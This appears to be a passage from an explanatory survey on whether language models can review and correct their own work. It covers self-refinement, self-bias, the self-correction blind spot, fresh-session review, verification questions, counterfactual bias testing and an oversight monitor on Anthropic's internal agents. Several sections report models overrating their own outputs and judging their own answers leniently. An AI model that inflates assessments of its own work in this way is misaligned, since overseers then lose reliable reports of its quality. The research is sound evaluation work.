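Self-review is most promising where a model is better at checking answers than at producing them. *Mind the Gap* (2024) studies this difference, called the generation-verification gap. For a reviewer that approves or refuses each answer, the gap is the accuracy of the approved answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. This is the same gain that Lu and colleagues measured, applied to a model's own answers. In the following illustration, a model has answered 100 questions, 60 of them correctly.

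| Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Accuracy of approved answers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 of 60 | 26 of 40 | 67.5% | +7.5 |
| 45 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 60% | 0 |
| 30 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 50% | −10 |

The gap is positive only if the model approves a larger share of its correct answers than of its wrong ones, which a model can fail to do even if it is good at the task.

*Mind the Gap* reports results for seven Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. With a multiple-choice check, the gap was positive for four models and negative for three, including the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. When the models reasoned step by step during the check, the gap was positive for all but the smallest. Whether a check helps can therefore depend on how the model is asked to do it.

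How well a model corrects its own mistakes also depends on the task. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research up to May 2024, gives several examples of tasks that are much easier to check than to do. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four given numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Finding a combination may take many attempts, but checking one takes a single calculation. Similarly, a reviewer can check a sentence that must contain five given words by looking for each word, and a list of politicians born in New York by checking each name.

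The officer's reviewer can check the sum of three periods of employment just as easily, but will find it harder to check a judgement about how much a shortfall in experience should count against someone.

### Correction without outside feedback

*Self-Refine* (2023) turned self-critique into a procedure that needs no training and only one model:

1. The model answers the request.
2. The same model receives its answer and writes feedback on it.
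3. The model rewrites the answer using the feedback.
4. The software repeats the second and third steps until it reaches a stopping condition.

In one example, a user mentions an interest in table tennis and the model gives a bland reply. The model then notes in its feedback that the reply contains no information about table tennis, and writes a more engaging one.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether procedures like this improve reasoning. They focused on intrinsic self-correction, in which the model gets no feedback from people, tools or other models. Their models answered a question, reviewed the answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. The table compares two ways of deciding when to stop. In one, the software checked each answer against the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched. In the other,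 the models decided for themselves whether to keep an answer.

| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds, stopping at the right answer | Two rounds, no outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, multi-step factual questions | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
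| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, multi-step factual questions | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Earlier studies had reported large gains from the first method. But this method never lets the model change a correct answer, so accuracy cannot fall. On the everyday knowledge questions, which have five options, random guessing would have produced a similar gain. GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of them wrong at first. If it had randomly picked an option it had not yet tried in each of the two rounds, it would have corrected half of these answers, raising its accuracy to 87.9%, compared with the reported 89.7%.

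Without the correct answers, the result depends on both kinds of change:

final accuracy = a + (1 − a)f − ab

Here a is the accuracy of the first answers, f is the share of wrong answers that the model fixes, and b is the share of right answers that it changes to wrong ones. A more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers to spoil. If 90% of its first answers are right, f must be more than nine times b for review to raise accuracy. For GPT-4 on school mathematics, where 95.5% of first answers were right, f had to be more than 21 times b.

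Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning, but the wording of the request also mattered. When the researchers told Llama 2 to report any serious problems in its answer, its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 62.0% to 43.5% after one round of review, compared with a fall to 58.0% when they asked it to verify the answer and explain. The models may have taken a request to report problems as a hint that the answer was wrong, much as Gemma gave too much weight to contrary advice in the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues.

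#### Weak first attempts

A poor first prompt can also make self-correction look better than it is. One of the original *Self-Refine* tests asked the model to write a text that included the concepts on a list. Self-correction raised the score from 44% to 67% using seven calls to the model, but the feedback mainly supplied instructions that the first prompt should have included. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirements more clearly in the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

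Calling a model more times can raise its accuracy even when its criticism doesn't help, so methods that use criticism should be compared with methods that make the same number of calls. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for debate, in which several copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers to mathematics problems. With nine responses each, debate was 83.0% accurate, compared with 88.2% for a simple majority vote.

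#### Conditions for success

Kamoi and colleagues found the same faults across much of the literature. In their assessment, no major study had shown under fair conditions that prompting alone could make models correct themselves on general tasks. Self-correction did work under any of three conditions:

- The task is much easier to check than to do.
- The model gets reliable information from outside, such as the results of running a program or a search for the relevant facts.
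- The model has been through extensive training for the purpose, often on more than 100,000 examples.

They identify feedback as the bottleneck, because models can usually improve an answer once they have a reliable account of what is wrong. If the officer pointed out that the model had left out the last job, it could probably correct the total, but getting it to notice the omission without help is harder.

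### Scores that rise without the quality

Repeated refinement can also make a model more satisfied with its work than the work deserves. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured this in six models on translation, writing and mathematics. They defined a model's self-bias as the average amount by which it overrates its own outputs:

self-bias = (1/n) × Σᵢ (model's score for output i − true score for output i)

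Translation scores ran from −25 to 0, with one point off for each minor error and five for each major one. One graduate student scored 50 Yoruba-to-English translations before refinement and 50 after ten rounds. Measured against the student's scores, self-bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.62 to 17.6 for Gemini, and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5. None of the three models' translations measurably improved.

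In one case, the source sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic, but GPT-4 wrote that "four rats without diabetes" had developed the disease. Over two refinements, it changed little except the phrasing, such as replacing "added" with "clarified" and then "elaborated". GPT-4's score for its own output rose from −11 to 0, while the human score went from −11 to −12 and back to −11.

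The procedure probably caused part of the increase, because the software kept a new version only if the model scored it higher than the last. Suppose all versions are equally good, and an unbiased judge is equally likely to score each one two points too high or two points too low. On average, the higher of two scores is one point too high, and the highest of four is 1.75 points too high. Xu and colleagues saw a similar rise when they skipped refinement and had a model choose its best translation from a batch. Llama 2 7B's self-bias was 8.75 points with one translation and 20.9 when it chose from 32.

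Selection can't explain why the scores were too high before the first refinement, or why the models seemed to favour their own phrasing. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated another system's translations, but scored them more generously after paraphrasing them, even though the paraphrases were generally worse. The refined texts were more fluent and easier to understand. If the payroll company let its model redraft each rejection until the model approved it, the officer might therefore get a more readable paragraph with a higher score, even though the decision was no sounder.

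Outside feedback gave better results. When a separate scoring system marked the errors in the translation about the mice, human raters' score for GPT-4's translation improved from −11 to −1 in two rounds. The scoring system had access to a correct translation, but it gave GPT-4 only the location, type and severity of each error. Larger model size also helped. Llama 2 70B's self-bias levelled off after five rounds, while that of the two smaller versions kept growing.

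### Claims that a model rejects when asked separately

Committing to an answer sometimes leads a model to make a mistake it could otherwise avoid. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) put 1,500 yes/no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4, 500 each on whether a number was prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities.

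Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 almost always began with "yes" or "no", before they could have worked out the answer, and then justified it. For example, GPT-4 wrongly said that 9677 was not prime because it was 13 × 745. When the researchers asked about the supporting claim alone in a new session, such as whether 13 was a factor of 9677, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

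These results support asking about one claim at a time in a fresh session. They don't show how accurate this kind of review is overall, because all the supporting claims were false. A model that tended to reject claims, true or false, would have scored just as well.

Asking the models to think step by step before answering prevented many of the original mistakes. The error rate fell to zero on the senator questions, to 10% or less on the prime number questions, and to 30% or less on the flight questions. Models that reason before they answer should therefore make this kind of mistake less often. But when GPT-4 still answered wrongly, it nearly always supported the answer with a claim that it would reject if asked about it separately.

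### The self-correction blind spot

Zhang and colleagues changed both the session and the question. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, kept the error the same and put it in either the user's text or the model's. For example, the question might be "What is 1 + 1?" and the wrong answer 3. In the external condition, the user's message contained both, and the model replied. In the internal condition, Tsui put the wrong answer at the start of the model's own reply and let the model continue.

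If a model corrects the error in the user's message, it has the knowledge to do so. Tsui therefore measures the blind spot by comparing the two conditions:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own text ÷ share corrected in the user's text)

Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the simplest errors in the user's text but only 42.7% of the same errors in its own, which gives a blind spot of 57.2%. A blind spot of 0% means that the model corrected errors equally often in both places, and 100% means that it corrected them only in the user's text. Tsui also sets the value to 0% if a model corrected no errors in either place.

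The main experiment tested 14 open models, without extended reasoning, on three sets of errors. The first set contained trivial mistakes, the second contained mistakes that GPT-4.1 had inserted into solutions to school mathematics problems, and the third contained real mistakes that language models had made on harder problems. The table shows how often the models reached the correct answer, averaged over all 14.

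| Collection | Error in the user's text | Error in the model's own text | Own text followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions (286) | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics (1,313) | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics (448) | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%, but the models differed widely. Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the trivial errors in its own text, while Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%. Tsui found similar blind spots in tests of logical deduction and of tracking objects as they change places.

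Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word contains no information about the mistake, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these errors. But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer, the kind of damage Huang and colleagues observed.

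The internal condition also differs from the officer's review because the model was continuing its own reply and nobody had asked it to check anything. If the officer asks about fairness in the original conversation, she starts a new turn and asks for a judgement. The blind spot is therefore better evidence of whether the model will correct itself while writing the rejection than of how it will answer her. Self-attribution bias is more direct evidence of how it will answer, because it concerns the ratings a model gives when asked. Tsui also notes that the label on the text and its place in the conversation changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

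#### Errors the model made itself

In the main experiment, the models had not written the errors presented as their own. Tsui's formula does not work for errors a model made naturally, because these are counted only if the model failed to correct them. The share corrected in the model's own text is therefore always zero, and the formula would give a blind spot of 100% for any model that corrected at least one of these errors in the user's text.

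Tsui instead moved these errors into the user's message and counted how many the model then corrected. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The corrected errors are ones the models could have caught before the move but did not. The rest are ambiguous, because the models may have lacked the knowledge to correct them or had it and still failed.

The low figures suggest that tests with planted errors poorly predict how well models correct real ones. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 65.2% of the errors planted in school mathematics when they came from the user, but only 9.9% of its own errors on another set of mathematics problems. The second set included harder problems, which accounts for some of the difference, but a model also tends to repeat its own mistakes when it checks them. For these small models, presenting the work as the user's would have corrected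 about one in ten of their own errors or fewer.

#### The training-data explanation

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples. People who write example answers for training usually submit polished ones, without false starts. In most of the training datasets for ordinary chat models that Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however", which often introduce a correction. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

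To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. The share of errors it corrected in its own text rose from 13.6% to 61.9% on the trivial questions and from 1.9% to 36.3% on school mathematics. The blind spot shrank by 76% across the three collections. Very few of the training examples were about mathematics, so the model had probably learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than new mathematical facts.

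This is good evidence that training can reduce the blind spot. It is weaker evidence that a lack of such examples caused it, because a remedy can work without addressing the cause. Tsui also found a pattern in the activations of two small models that distinguished the model's text from the user's. Shifting Llama 3.1 8B's activations along this pattern raised its correction rate on school mathematics from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, while a random shift of the same size raised it only to 2.8%. "Wait" barely changed the activations along this pattern, so it probably works in another way.

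#### A mathematical account

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose that the cause lies in how disturbances spread through a model as it writes. They represent each step by a matrix that shows how a small change in the model's activations affects those at the next step, and multiply the matrices together. The spectral radius of the product, ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If ρ is below 1, a disturbance eventually fades under repeated application of the product. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is 1 or more, and that a word such as "Wait" overcomes it when the strength of its effect, κ, passes a threshold:

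κ > (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ)

The theory has serious problems. For any ρ above 1, the threshold is negative, so every word should work. Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge that the threshold has no content in this range, yet they place the blind spot there. To explain Tsui's result for "Wait", they use a ρ of 0.95, where their theory predicts no blind spot. Their proof also derives that κ must be below the threshold, then concludes that κ must be above it.

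Petrova and Vejsiu's explanation depends on the model having generated the error itself, but the models in Tsui's main experiment had not generated the errors in either condition. Petrova and Vejsiu's reported data are also hard to reconcile. They give 64.5% as the uncorrected blind spot for their experiments, but that figure is Tsui's average for 14 other models, and the rates they list for their own four text models average about 36%. The training-data explanation is much stronger because it has direct experimental support.

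### Training for self-correction

A model can be trained to improve its answers on a second attempt. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes SCoRe, which trains a model on its own successive attempts at a problem. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the trained model's accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points from the first attempt to the second, without outside feedback.

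Most of the improvement over the original model came from leaving correct answers alone. Training raised the share of wrong answers the model fixed (f in the earlier formula) from 9.5% to 14.5%, and lowered the share of right answers it changed to wrong ones (b) from 15.8% to 1.4%.

How well the model learned to correct mistakes depended on whose mistakes it practised on. Pair-SFT, an alternative training method, did almost as well as SCoRe at repairing a fixed set of faulty programs, but it made the model worse at correcting its own programs. SCoRe improved the model at both tasks, and on one programming test the model's second attempts were 12.2 points more accurate than its first.

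#### Reasoning models

Models that reason at length before answering have learned to check and revise their work as they go, so the failures of 2023 don't describe them well. Tsui found that the blind spot in open reasoning models was small and sometimes negative. A version of Llama 70B trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 corrected 91.6% of the school mathematics errors in its own text and 88.9% of those in the user's text. But an 8B version still had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions.

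Adding "Wait" brought several non-reasoning models close to their reasoning counterparts. On errors in its own text, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 56.7% without "Wait" and 90.2% with it, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 90.8%. This suggests that much of the reasoning models' advantage on this test comes from being more likely to reconsider.

Newer models can also be very good at detecting errors when asked. In experiments by Khullar and colleagues, GPT-5 separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly when the patches appeared as the user's text. But Lu and colleagues found that newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from reviewing their own answers.

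### When self-critique helps

Self-critique is most useful when the officer can turn her concern into a question that has a definite answer and is easier to check than the original decision was to make. "Add up the applicant's periods of management experience" is a better request than "Was this rejection fair?" because the model can do the sum without defending the rejection, and she can compare the result with the paragraph. Evidence from outside the model, such as a calculator's result or a program's test results, helps further.

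Letting the model replace its answer without such evidence is riskier. If most of the company's first decisions are sound, a reviewer that overturns even a small share of the sound ones can do more harm than good. The company would need to test the reviewer on both correct and faulty decisions to find out whether it does.

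## Ways to arrange the review

The officer can't retrain her model, but she can decide what information to give it, how to ask for the review, and who else takes part. Logging the earlier reasoning would restore some of the missing information, and using a model from another family would avoid some of the original model's errors. Each arrangement solves only part of the problem, so her choice depends on which obstacle worries her most.

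### A fresh session

A new conversation removes the history in which the model wrote the output and the label that marks the output as its own. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether this helps a model find errors. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces in Korean: ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. For example, one program for counting business days treated Saturdays as working days. The same model then reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions.

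The figures below come from the second version of the paper, which withdraws some claims made in the first. F1 again combines precision (here the share of reported errors that were real) with recall (the share of planted errors the review found).

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work alone | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The full history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
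| Fresh session with the request | The work and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The full history and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Only the fresh session's advantage over a second review in the same session is robust (p = 0.004 after correcting for three comparisons). Its lead over a single same-session review is 1.5 points and could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The fresh session scored higher than the single review in the first run (37.2% to 25.7%) but lower in the second (25.0% to 28.6%). The first version of the paper tested only the first run.

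A language difference complicates even the robust result. The fresh sessions wrote their reviews in English, while the same-session reviewers wrote theirs in Korean. The model may reason better in English, which would favour the fresh sessions, but the scoring program compared keywords with a list of errors in Korean, which would count against reviews in English. Song can't say which effect was larger.

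#### The run with no traceable source

Song excluded the third run of the single same-session review. The session that managed the experiment had copied each review into structured files, and the model's raw output was not kept. For this run, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote those files, so Song could not confirm that they were unedited reviews.

The excluded run had an F1 of only 19.4%. If Song had kept it, the fresh session's lead over all three alternatives would have been statistically significant. Song calls the remaining runs unverified rather than clean. As with the payroll paragraph, the tidy records alone did not reveal the problem, and Song found it only by also examining the script.

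#### Planted errors and leniency

Planted errors may make same-session review look better than it is. Khullar and colleagues found that GPT-5 judged its own patches less accurately when they were presented as its own message, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's patches almost perfectly when they were presented the same way. A planted error is more like the second case. Claude wrote the errors in Song's experiment, but it did so on purpose, not while trying to get the work right. When a model makes a natural mistake, the session may also contain the reasoning that led to it, which the model may find convincing again.

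The fresh session's advantage could therefore be larger for natural mistakes than for planted ones. But its success rate on natural mistakes would probably be lower, because a model that made a mistake for lack of knowledge still lacks that knowledge in a new session. In Tsui's experiments, Llama 3.1 8B corrected most of the errors planted in school mathematics, but only about a tenth of its own errors on another set of problems.

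#### What the fresh reviewer lacks

Song estimates that a review in a fresh session takes about 5,000 tokens, compared with more than 50,000 for a typical session that produces the work. But a fresh session lacks background knowledge. It found 13% of the errors that concerned the work's intended environment, compared with 18% for the single same-session review, although Song did not test this difference. Adding the original request didn't improve the fresh review, and may have made it worse (p = 0.057). The officer should still include the job advertisement, because a reviewer can't check whether the paragraph applies the advertised criteria without knowing them.

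Song's own paper shows the limits of reviewing only the text of a draft. One fresh session found 15 errors. A later one focused on the references and found ten more, including wrong or invented author names in seven of the 15 references. The first version still attributed to Tsui two figures that do not appear in Tsui's paper. Song removed them after checking every citation against its source, which a reviewer with only the draft could not have done.

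### Further rounds of review

*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) reused the 30 pieces of work to test whether a second review helps when one fresh review misses most of the errors. In the main two-round version, the first reviewer wrote questions for the author, a separate session answered them, and a new reviewer received the work with the questions and answers. Another version left out the answers, and a third restarted the review from scratch. All the reviews were in Korean, which removed the language problem of the earlier study.

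| Review | Planted errors found (of 5) | False alarms | Repeated findings | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 37.6% |
| Second round with questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 | 29.3% |
| Second round with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 30.3% |
| Second round from scratch | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 26.3% |

The extra rounds found a few more real errors but also raised many more false alarms. With questions and answers, the second round added about nine false alarms for each new real error. Song attributes this to pressure to report something after the first round has found the easier errors. In a small pilot, a third round lowered F1 again.

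The answers also distracted some reviewers. In the pilot, the second reviewer also had to check the author's answers, and in one case three of its four new findings were complaints about them. Song then told the reviewers to focus on the work itself, but false alarms fell only slightly.

Part of the decline comes from the scoring, which counts a repeated finding against precision. Without that penalty, the gap between one review and two separate reviews would shrink from 11 points to 6. The officer might still accept the extra work of a second round, despite its low F1, if a missed error costs the company far more than a false alarm and a person can dismiss the false alarms quickly.

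In the follow-up, the single fresh review found 52.9% of the planted errors, nearly twice the 27.1% found in the first study. Song explains that the new scoring program handles Korean word endings better, and reports that rescoring the earlier reviews gives comparable figures. The 27.1% is therefore probably too low, but even under the new scoring, the fresh session missed almost half of the errors. The follow-up had no same-session condition, so it can't restore support for the claim that a fresh session beats a single review in the original session.

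Separate reviews are more useful if the officer looks for agreement among them. Song took three independent reviews and kept only findings that at least two of them reported. This used three times the compute of a single review and raised F1 slightly, from 37.6% to 39.3%. Song did not report a significance test for the difference. Voting removes false alarms that vary from run to run but, like self-consistency, keeps any that the model raises every time.

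### Questions asked without the draft

A fresh reviewer still reads the model's conclusions, and may repeat them. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this by having a model answer questions about its draft without seeing the draft. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers the user's request.
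2. It reads its answer and writes questions that would test the facts in it.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It revises the original answer in light of the new ones.

The third step can take several forms. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers together while the draft is still in its context. In the factored version, the software sends the model each question separately, without the draft or the other answers. A further option is to compare each new answer with the draft and mark any conflict before the model revises.

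For example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. When asked only where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago.

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the method on Llama 65B, an open model from 2023. In one task, the model wrote short biographies, and a separate program with access to reference texts checked the facts. The last two columns are approximate because they are products of averages.

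| Method | Facts supported | Facts per biography | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factored, with a comparison | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Hiding the draft helped a little, and the explicit comparison helped more. On a simpler task, listing people of a given profession from a given city, the best version cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per question. It also cut correct names from 0.59 to 0.38, so the method removed about three quarters of the errors and about a third of the right answers. It also takes more computing time, because a long answer can need dozens of separate questions.

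The wording of the questions matters too. On a harder list task, precision was 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions. In examples from ChatGPT, the model tended to agree with the claim in a yes/no question, whether it was right or wrong.

For the applicant with three management jobs, the officer could paste in the application without the paragraph and ask, "Which management posts has this person held, and for how long?" The model would have to read the list again because it would have no total to copy. Asking "Is it true that she has four years and three months of experience?" would be worse because it supplies the wrong answer.

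The method is much less effective against errors the model makes consistently. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that the model answers the checking questions from its own knowledge, so without outside data it may confirm a wrong answer. If the model doesn't recognise the payroll software's old name, it won't recognise it in a separate question either. A search of the software company's website could correct that. Neither the search nor the questions would reveal whether an applicant's name had affected the decision, because the questions cover only facts somebody thought to check.

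### Hidden authorship

If a judge favours text that it recognises as its own, disguising the text might make the judge fairer. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this with multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Two models each chose an option and gave a reason, and then one of them judged which answer was better. They focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

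A third model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Human raters found no difference in quality between the original and altered answers. The table shows how often four judges chose the correct answer over their own wrong one.

| Judge | Original wording | Two words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
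| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

The swap helped every judge, but three of the four still preferred their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Damage to the answers probably doesn't explain the improvement, because in the main experiment with five other models, the same alterations had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer.

The improvement may not have come entirely from hiding the author. Kimi K2's ability to pick out its own answers fell only from 67.0% to 65.9%, while its accuracy in the difficult cases rose by more than three percentage points. When Mahbub and Feng included cases where the judge's own answer was the right one, overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for the other three.

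Mahbub and Feng tried a more thorough disguise by having the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. Self-preference rose instead of falling further as they had expected, and the judges became better at identifying their own answers. The judge could no longer go by style, so it apparently recognised its own answer as the one it agreed with.

This "shared belief", as Mahbub and Feng call it, is hard to call favouritism, because a judge that has misread the passage will mark the wrong answer correct whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues attributed most apparent self-preference to this kind of poor judgement. Eliminating this effect completely would mean stopping the judge from relying on its beliefs about what is correct.

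The officer has only one paragraph to review, so the experiment doesn't match her case closely. Pasting the paragraph into a fresh session without naming an author removes the most obvious clue to who wrote it. Changing a few words might remove a little more, but it would also alter the text she has to certify. For example, a synonym for "management" could change what the paragraph claims about the applicant. Rewording also wouldn't stop the model from accepting the same reasons again.

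### Altered inputs

The officer can rerun the screening with one detail changed instead of asking for a verdict. If the payroll applicant is a woman, for example, the officer can give the model the original instructions and the same application under a man's name. If the model now accepts the applicant, the name may have caused the rejection. But the model's decisions are partly random, so it might also have accepted the original application on a second attempt.

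She therefore needs many applications. Suppose she makes a copy of 1,000 past applications from women, each with a man's name, and runs both versions. The model gives the same decision on both versions of 930. In 50 pairs it rejects only the version with the woman's name, and in 20 it rejects only the version with the man's name. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues used to find unstated factors, compares the two kinds of flip:

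statistic = (n₁ − n₂)² ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flips in each direction. If the name made no difference, the officer would expect about 35 of each. The actual result is:

(50 − 20)² ÷ (50 + 20) = 900 ÷ 70 ≈ 12.9

The threshold at the usual 5% level is 3.84. A result as high as 12.9 would occur by chance about three times in 10,000, so she has strong evidence that the name affects this model's decisions. The effect is three percentage points, which is the difference in flips divided by the number of pairs (30 ÷ 1,000).

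With only 100 pairs and the same proportions, there would be five flips in one direction and two in the other:

(5 − 2)² ÷ (5 + 2) = 9 ÷ 7 ≈ 1.3

This is far below the threshold. The approximation behind the threshold isn't accurate with only seven flips, but an exact calculation leads to the same conclusion. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 45% of the time. The effect is still three points, but the officer hasn't collected enough pairs to detect it. At these rates, she would need about 300 pairs for a 50% chance of passing the threshold and about 600 for an 80% chance.

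#### Why the test can't settle one decision

The 1,000 pairs are evidence about how the model treats names in general. Suppose the payroll applicant's own pair is one of the 50 in which the model rejected only the woman's version. If random variation explains the 20 pairs in which it rejected only the man's version, it could also explain about 20 of these 50. The name would then account for the other 30 or so, but there is no way to tell which group the applicant's pair belongs to.

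Even if the applicant's pair is among the 930 that did not change, her name could still have affected the original decision, because the run that rejected her four months ago may have gone differently. As with the career break, repeating her application many times would show how often her name matters, but not whether it mattered in that run.

For many purposes the officer doesn't need to know. If the process penalises women's names, the company has reason to stop using it and have people reconsider all the rejections, including this one.

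#### What the test leaves out

The test compares flips in opposite directions, so it can miss effects that cancel out. If a woman's name hurt applicants for technical jobs and helped applicants for office jobs equally often, the flips might split 35 to 35 and the statistic would be zero. The officer could look for this by testing each type of job separately. She could also run unaltered applications twice to see how often decisions flip by chance.

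Testing many features creates the opposite risk, a false alarm. Arcuschin and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the 5% level by the number of features they tested. If she does the same with 20 features, the threshold rises to about 9.1, and the result of 12.9 still exceeds it.

The model has no chance to be lenient here, because nobody asks it to evaluate its own work. But this method won't reveal a mistake that affects both versions equally. The model that doesn't recognise the payroll software's old name will reject the applicant whichever version it sees. Changing only the applicant's name also leaves out factors connected with it, such as the career break.

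This method takes 2,000 runs for 1,000 pairs, plus the work of preparing and checking the copies. The company must also have kept the applications and original instructions, and still be able to run the same model with the same settings.

### Independent reviewers

Accountants faced the problem of self-review long before language models existed. The ethics code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) lists a "self-review threat" to professional judgement, which is the risk that accountants will not properly evaluate their own or a colleague's earlier work or judgements when relying on them in a current task. For example, an auditor who had prepared a company's accounts would face this threat when auditing them.

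The code requires accountants to eliminate such threats, reduce them to an acceptable level with safeguards, or decline the work. But when a firm audits a listed company or another organisation of significant public interest, it may not provide other services that might create a self-review threat to the audit.

The rule applies to the relationship, so nobody has to prove that a particular auditor was biased. This suits language models too, because some judge their own work leniently and others harshly, and a company may not know which kind it has. The rule also extends to an auditor's colleagues, and a similar concern applies to related models. Kim et al. found that models from the same company share more errors, so another model from the original supplier may be less independent than it appears.

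The comparison has limits. An accountant remembers the earlier work and may lose money or reputation if it turns out to be wrong. The officer can have the model review its work in a fresh session, with no memory of the original run, which an audit firm can't do with its staff. However, two sessions with the same model have the same weights and therefore many of the same misconceptions, whereas two accountants at one firm have different knowledge.

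Independence is also of little use without evidence. Auditors ask for invoices, bank statements and contracts as well as the finished accounts. An outside reviewer given only the application and the paragraph of reasons would be no better informed than the original model.

#### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, provides a current example on a much larger scale. Its R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models perform. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

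By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate how much Claude had contributed. This is strictly self-review only where the same weights did both the work and the rating, but the same obstacles can arise when the weights differ.

The records may not contain enough information to judge Claude's share of the work. If an engineer had an idea over lunch and then gave Claude a short instruction, the written record could overstate Claude's share. A rating model might also repeatedly give Claude too much or too little credit across thousands of records. If Anthropic used the same model and instructions for both months, a constant error would distort the 26% more than it would distort the rise since February.

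Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that standard methods are lacking. Anthropic also plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations to monitor key figures such as the 26%. These evaluators would have access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

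An evaluator could also test for bias by replacing "Claude" with the name of another company's model in a sample of records and having Anthropic's model rate both versions. Both versions would describe the same degree of automation, so a consistent difference between the ratings would be evidence of bias. Having people rate a sample without seeing the model's ratings would help reveal errors that affect both versions.

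The same post describes checks on the AI agents themselves. According to Mint, an online monitor examines every action by agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform before the action takes effect, and in August the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. These checks do not test the index. Nor can the monitor's quality be judged from its low rate of blocked decisions, because harmful actions could be rare or the monitor could be missing them. To measure the monitor's false approval rate, Anthropic would need to test it on actions already known to be harmful.

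#### Outside access and its limits

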